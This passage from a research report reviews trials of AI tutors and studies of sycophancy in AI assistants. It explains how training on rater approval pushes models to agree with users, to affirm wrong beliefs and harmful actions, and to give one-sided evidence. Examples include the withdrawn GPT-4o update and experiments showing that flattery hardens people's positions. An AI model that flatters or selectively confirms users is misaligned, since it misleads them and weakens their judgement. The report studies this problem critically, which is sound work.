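Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, ran a trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 with 2,379 students and 30 instructors. They randomly chose which instructors would add an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Their recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the tutor, though the evidence for this estimate was weaker.

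This was hardly a trial of withholding answers, because the default mode gave direct answers. Instructors could choose a mode that guided students towards a solution, but only two had it on at the end of term. Students sought information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, and asked for feedback on their own work in fewer than 1%.

It is also doubtful that the tutor caused the loss. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the whole loss of 0.37 standard deviations came from the students who used the tutor, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average. That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which is hard to believe after one or two conversations.

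The tutor could have affected other students indirectly, for example if instructors changed their teaching because they expected students to use it. But instructors also award the grades and set the online activities, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers or a few courses with little online work could make a large difference. The trial is therefore weak evidence that using a tutor harms learning, though it does give universities a good reason to test such tools before adopting them.

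### Why the tutor trials disagree

The benefit was much larger in a third trial from 2026. Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past about 10% of their peers, and that stronger students gained the most.

The trials differed most obviously in how students came to use the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers led its use. In Tennessee, practice was compulsory but students mostly chose whether to talk to the tutor, and in Maryland they could ignore the tool completely. The students also differed, because the Tennessee trial enrolled only children who were behind in mathematics. If stronger students gain most from such tutors, this could explain part of the gap.

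Other trials also suggest that involving teachers helps. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI tools designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, although the true effect could plausibly be between 0.06 and 0.59. Most of the tests were supervised paper exams, so they measure what students can do alone better than the final grades in Maryland do.

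*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial by Google and the education company Eedi, in which human tutors vetted every message that an AI drafted for 165 students. The platform opened a conversation when a student's answer revealed a misunderstanding, so students didn't have to ask for help. Students with the AI's help solved 66% of new problems on later topics, compared with 61% for students who had human tutors alone. This suggests that an AI can tutor well when people check its messages, but the trial doesn't show how well it would tutor alone.

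None of these trials assigned some students to a tutor that withholds answers and others to an otherwise identical tutor that gives them. They therefore provide more evidence about how schools introduce a tutor than about whether it should withhold answers.

### Whether people choose to be challenged

A feature that improves judgement should lead people to accept fewer errors without putting them off good advice. Forcing designs partly do this. In the meal experiment, they raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and apparently lowered it by about five when the AI was right. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people also accepted fewer errors when the AI expressed doubt. Questions helped people judge arguments, a related skill. Nobody has yet shown that critiques reduce overreliance or that they put people off good advice.

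Hint-giving tutors are harder to classify because their main purpose is to protect learning. Many students evidently ignore educational software whatever its style, so the low use of Khanmigo doesn't necessarily mean that students avoid a tutor that won't give answers. Far fewer students tried the Maryland tutor, which gave answers by default. *Access is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on two trials in elementary schools, found that nearly half of the pupils left to use an AI reading platform independently never did so, despite having time set aside for it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use Khanmigo as a good tutor but "most students don't use it that way".

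Teachers can get students to use a tool more by assigning work in it. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that teachers set problems in an AI tutor called Goblins, and half of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona solved at least two a week with it. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week or more. Employers could similarly require staff to answer before they see an AI's suggestion, but nobody can assign such a tool to an adult at home who asks an assistant about a job offer.

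Evidence on whether people would choose to use these interfaces is limited and mostly discouraging. People were less willing to use a system again when it admitted doubt in the first person, and participants expected to ignore critiques when they were busy. However, these are reactions to a single session, and none of the trials followed adults who could choose each day between an assistant that challenged them and one that did not.

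People sometimes like what helps them learn. In an econometrics course in Chile, guidance on how to learn with an AI assistant led students to use it more like a tutor. They rated the assistant more useful, and their final-exam performance improved. Guidance doesn't change the tool, so students can still get a direct answer when that is all they need.

A switch in the interface is another way to leave the choice to the user. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop, describes a tool that lets students switch between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question", and some developers now offer similar study modes. A switch avoids the constant criticism that Sarkar warned about. But a student with an essay due in an hour can switch back to answers, and the people who most need the questions may be the least likely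 to choose them.

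## How developers train assistants to agree or to encourage independence

Many users never switch on a study mode, so an assistant's default behaviour probably affects more people than any optional feature. Developers shape that behaviour in training, and rewarding responses that people approve of tends to produce assistants that agree with their users.

### From approval to agreement

Suppose the pharmacist decides to take the job. The firm has made its offer by phone but hasn't sent a contract. She plans to resign tomorrow and asks an assistant to make her resignation letter sound warmer. The assistant could just return a warmer letter, or it could first tell her that waiting for a signed contract would be safer and then give her the same letter.

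In training, people compare pairs of replies like these. A rater may prefer the letter without the warning because it does exactly what the user asked, or because the warning feels like a reproach. The rater will never find out whether the contract arrived. The model that developers fit to these choices, called the reward model, gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one reply to the other. In the usual version,

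chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of raters prefer the letter without the warning, that reply scores about 0.4 higher.

Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty, whose strength is usually called β, for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If training runs to completion, a score gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply by e^(0.4/β). Training can therefore turn the preference of a modest majority of raters into something the assistant does almost every time. An assistant that started out giving each reply half the time would leave out the warning about 88% of the time if β were 0.2, and about 98% of the time if β were 0.1.

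The numbers are invented, and real training also rewards other qualities, such as accuracy. Raters who notice the missing contract may well prefer the warning. But a reward model also scores responses to requests that no rater has seen. If raters tended to prefer agreement in the examples it was trained on, it will tend to reward agreement in responses to new requests too.

The process can continue after release. The pharmacist likes her letter and gives it a thumbs-up that evening, weeks before she could learn that the firm has changed its mind. If the developer trains on such ratings, her rating counts in favour of leaving out the warning. Claude users likewise gave above-average ratings to conversations that had the potential to disempower them.

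*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper led by Mrinank Sharma, found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply raters chose. Raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Approval ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy, however, because the 2023 paper found some in a model that had not yet been trained on them.

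### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" to mean affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. An assistant can contradict a user and still be sycophantic in this sense, for example by telling someone who fears she did wrong that she did what was right for her.

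The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of their replies that took a side. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, so it would be about 87%. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harmful conduct.

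The most quoted result comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team took 2,000 posts whose writers the community had blamed, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. That figure alone is weak evidence that models favour the user, since random verdicts would give about 50%. The researchers would also need to know how often models blamed people whom the community had cleared. The ordinary requests for advice are better evidence, because the human advisers there were free to side with the user or not.

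Models also agree with users' factual errors. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests of seven model families in which a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with a wrong belief 64% of the time on average.

### Agreement after a quarrel

Sycophancy doesn't fit the definition of deference very well, because users who hear their own opinion repeated have not adopted anyone else's. The danger is that they become too sure of that opinion because the assistant's agreement looks like an independent view. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

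In two of the three experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum, on the side the community had judged wrong. They read a reply that affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were on seven-point scales when the reply was sycophantic.

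| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

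In the live chat, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, and they trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Some participants in the second experiment were also told that a person had written the reply. They trusted it more than those who thought an AI had written it, but sycophancy changed both groups' judgement of the quarrel by about the same amount. Flattery from a friend might therefore do as much damage as flattery from an AI, though few friends are available as often.

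These experiments compare approval with disapproval but lack a group that received no advice, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from sycophantic replies making people stubborn and how much from critical replies making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues did not use a neutral reply because people often read neutrality as approval. The right conclusion is also harder to judge in the live chat, because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and some participants may have been in the right. They measured participants' intentions after one session and did not follow up to see whether people reconciled.

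*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) addresses the lack of a baseline by comparing a sycophantic AI with one designed to remain impartial and present several perspectives. Two of its studies add an AI that questions the user's views. It reports harm to how people experience dealing with each other, which the experiments on quarrels did not measure.

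### Political opinions and one-sided facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made them more certain of those attitudes. They also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. People preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them, and thought the sycophantic ones were less biased.

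The researchers traced the change in attitudes to a one-sided choice of facts. People's enjoyment came from the validation, as PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* also reports. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided facts would therefore make the chatbot less pleasant without making it much safer. The experiments on quarrels support this, since a warm, humanlike style and a neutral, machinelike one had much the same effect on people's judgement.

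### How agreeable evidence misleads a careful person

Batista and Griffiths argue that sycophancy can mislead even someone without the common tendency to look for evidence that fits what they already believe. They consider an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who revises her beliefs by the right amount each time she sees new evidence. She forms a hypothesis, tells a chatbot about it and receives an example. A sycophantic chatbot draws that example from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would draw it from the world as it is.

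They illustrate this with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them, which in this version is that all three are even. Suppose the game uses only numbers from 2 to 20, and a player thinks the true rule and "even numbers that go up by two" are equally likely. The narrower rule allows 8 sequences and the true rule allows 1,000. The chatbot then shows her 8-10-12, which it chose to fit the narrower rule. If she assumes it was picked at random from the sequences the real rule allows, she will correctly calculate that it is 125 times as likely under the narrower rule, and become more than 99% sure of the wrong answer. A random sequence such as 14-4-10 would have ruled that answer out.

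Batista and Griffiths also prove a more general result. Let *h* be any hypothesis, *d*₀ what the players saw at the start and *d*₁ the example from the sycophantic chatbot. If players state hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, then

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Taken together, the chatbot's examples exactly match what the players already expected to see, so on average they can't move the players towards the truth. Each player still grows surer of her own hypothesis as the examples accumulate. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar model in which the user also proposes a bolder version of the idea each time the chatbot approves of the last one.

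The proof assumes that the user doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its examples. A user who knew that it always picked confirming ones would learn nothing from them.

Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play three rounds of the game with GPT-5.1, under five sets of instructions.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
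| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, but told to praise the player | 11.8% |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

Players who used GPT-5.1 with no special instruction did about as poorly at finding the answer as players whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose about as much. The difference between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random sequences is large and very unlikely to be chance, but the researchers had not predicted it. They had predicted that players shown confirming sequences would do worse than players shown contradicting ones, and that gap (8.4% versus 14.1%) could easily be chance.

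It is also debatable whether the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic here, because offering an example that fits the player's guess is a natural way to run the game and need not result from training on approval. Players the chatbot praised did no worse than those it did not praise, which again suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than flattery.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports more favourable results. The ordinary language model it tested was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it brought people's choices closer together on average and made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. An assistant that leans towards the user's opinion may still supply facts the user lacked. People also became more confident, which is less worrying when they are more often right. A more sycophantic version of the model brought choices together less, so sycophancy still reduced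 the benefit. According to the paper, the results could be worse on questions tied to people's identity, such as the political topics Rathje and colleagues used.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their assistants should behave, and both reject sycophancy. They differ more in what they mean by respecting a user's autonomy.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, dated January 2026, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It asks Claude to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of giving "empty validation", and to favour "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". One reason is that an assistant that nudges millions of people towards its own views could make a society think more alike.

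Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. They treat the case differently if the person has said she wants to improve. They also compare an assistant to a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people may trust without checking as long as their trust responds to how reliable the source is. Lange's conditions for deferring to AI rest on a similar idea.

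The test of what someone would endorse on reflection shares some of the difficulty of Marcuse's concept of false needs, because both depend on what a person would say in circumstances that may never arise. But an assistant can at least ask the user, and she can answer for herself.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as a tool and aims to maximise users' autonomy and their freedom to customise it. It ranks instructions by authority. A few rules are fixed, but most are defaults that users can change, partly so that the assistant will "avoid being paternalistic". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults. A user's writing style can be enough to change the assistant's tone, but she has to ask explicitly before it departs from truthfulness or objectivity. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's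 benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The pharmacist's belief that her new job is secure is one such premise.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should supply the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. This rules out part of what Sarkar wants from a provocateur, which is to question whether work is worth doing. The assistant could still tell the user that the plan underestimates the cost of regulation, because that objection serves a goal the user already has.

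OpenAI's document mostly uses autonomy to mean that users can get what they ask for, though it also says they should have the information they need to make their own decisions. Anthropic's document includes that freedom and adds the ability to reach conclusions through one's own reasoning. A student who types "just give me the answer" is exercising the freedom to get what they ask for, but gives up some of the chance to reason through the problem themselves.

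In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added separate modes for students. ChatGPT's study mode, Claude's learning mode and Gemini's Guided Learning all lead the user through a problem step by step, with questions and explanations. Anthropic's version for programmers leaves small pieces of code for the user to write.

### What the models do

Both companies say that their models fall short of these documents. OpenAI describes the *Model Spec* as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured the gap in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, using 596 short test conversations that cover every section on text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

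These scores are weak evidence of whether a model encourages independence. They combine rules on everything from dangerous requests to writing style, and count each test equally regardless of how often such requests occur. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, including its own, though people checked the grading instructions. Most importantly, the tests examine a model's reply to a simple request, and a reply can follow every rule but still leave a user less inclined to think. Only an experiment with users would reveal that effect.

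HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, is a more relevant benchmark. It tests whether assistants encourage learning, correct misinformation and leave important decisions to the user, among other things. The researchers found low to moderate support for users' agency overall, with large differences between developers and between kinds of behaviour. More capable models did not consistently do better. Claude models gave the most support overall but the least on avoiding manipulation of the user's values, so a single score for "independence" could hide a serious weakness. This benchmark also examines only the assistants' replies, not their effects on users.

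### Who decides when a user should think

A user who asks for an answer may want nothing more. She may have thought about the matter for a week, or know far more about it than her short message suggests. If a company trains its assistant to answer her tax question with another question, the company has decided that she should spend her time practising working out her taxes. Users would then be deferring to the company about when to think for themselves. Kant complained of guardians who kept people from using their own understanding, and a company that makes users exercise theirs is also acting as a guardian.

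The objection is strong against assistants that withhold answers from adults, but weaker against those that volunteer a concern. If the pharmacist gets her letter along with a sentence about the contract, she can still resign tomorrow, and she now knows something relevant to the choice. Askell and colleagues similarly say that Claude may voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed but should still try to fix it that way. They also want Claude to avoid lecturing, needless warnings and condescension, so the sentence about the contract should be short.

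A company can't avoid the choice by leaving users alone, because every assistant has some default behaviour. If nobody chooses it deliberately, raters' preferences will largely determine it. Users' preferences don't settle the matter either. People in the experiments on quarrels were more willing to return to the chatbot that agreed with them, but they hadn't been told that it would have agreed whatever they had done. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to fix the problem and call for regulators to require audits before release. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found little evidence that competition or users' choices push AI towards more harmful sycophancy, so it is still unclear whether market forces are a reason to regulate.

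Opt-in modes answer the objection most fully, because the user decides. She can also decide in advance, for example by telling the assistant always to criticise her plans before helping with them. This suits people who know they will be tempted by the quick answer later. The objection is weaker for children, since parents and teachers already decide when children should practise.

Another reply is to vary the default with the task. The earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile gives a rough guide. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that resigning early will make the pharmacist lose a month's work, or about 9,600 minutes, and that she would heed a warning half the time. The warning saves her nearly five minutes on average and takes perhaps ten seconds to read. A warning about a clumsy phrase in a text to a friend would rarely be worth those ten seconds. The calculation leaves out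 the annoyance of being second-guessed, which some people would mind more than the lost time.

Varying the default is harder when the right behaviour depends on who is asking. Someone who types "5/6 − 1/3" may be a pupil who needs the practice or a carpenter about to cut a board. The assistant could ask which, but that would irritate the carpenter, and the pupil might lie. It could also give the answer and offer in one line to explain the method, which takes almost none of the carpenter's time but helps the pupil only if they accept.
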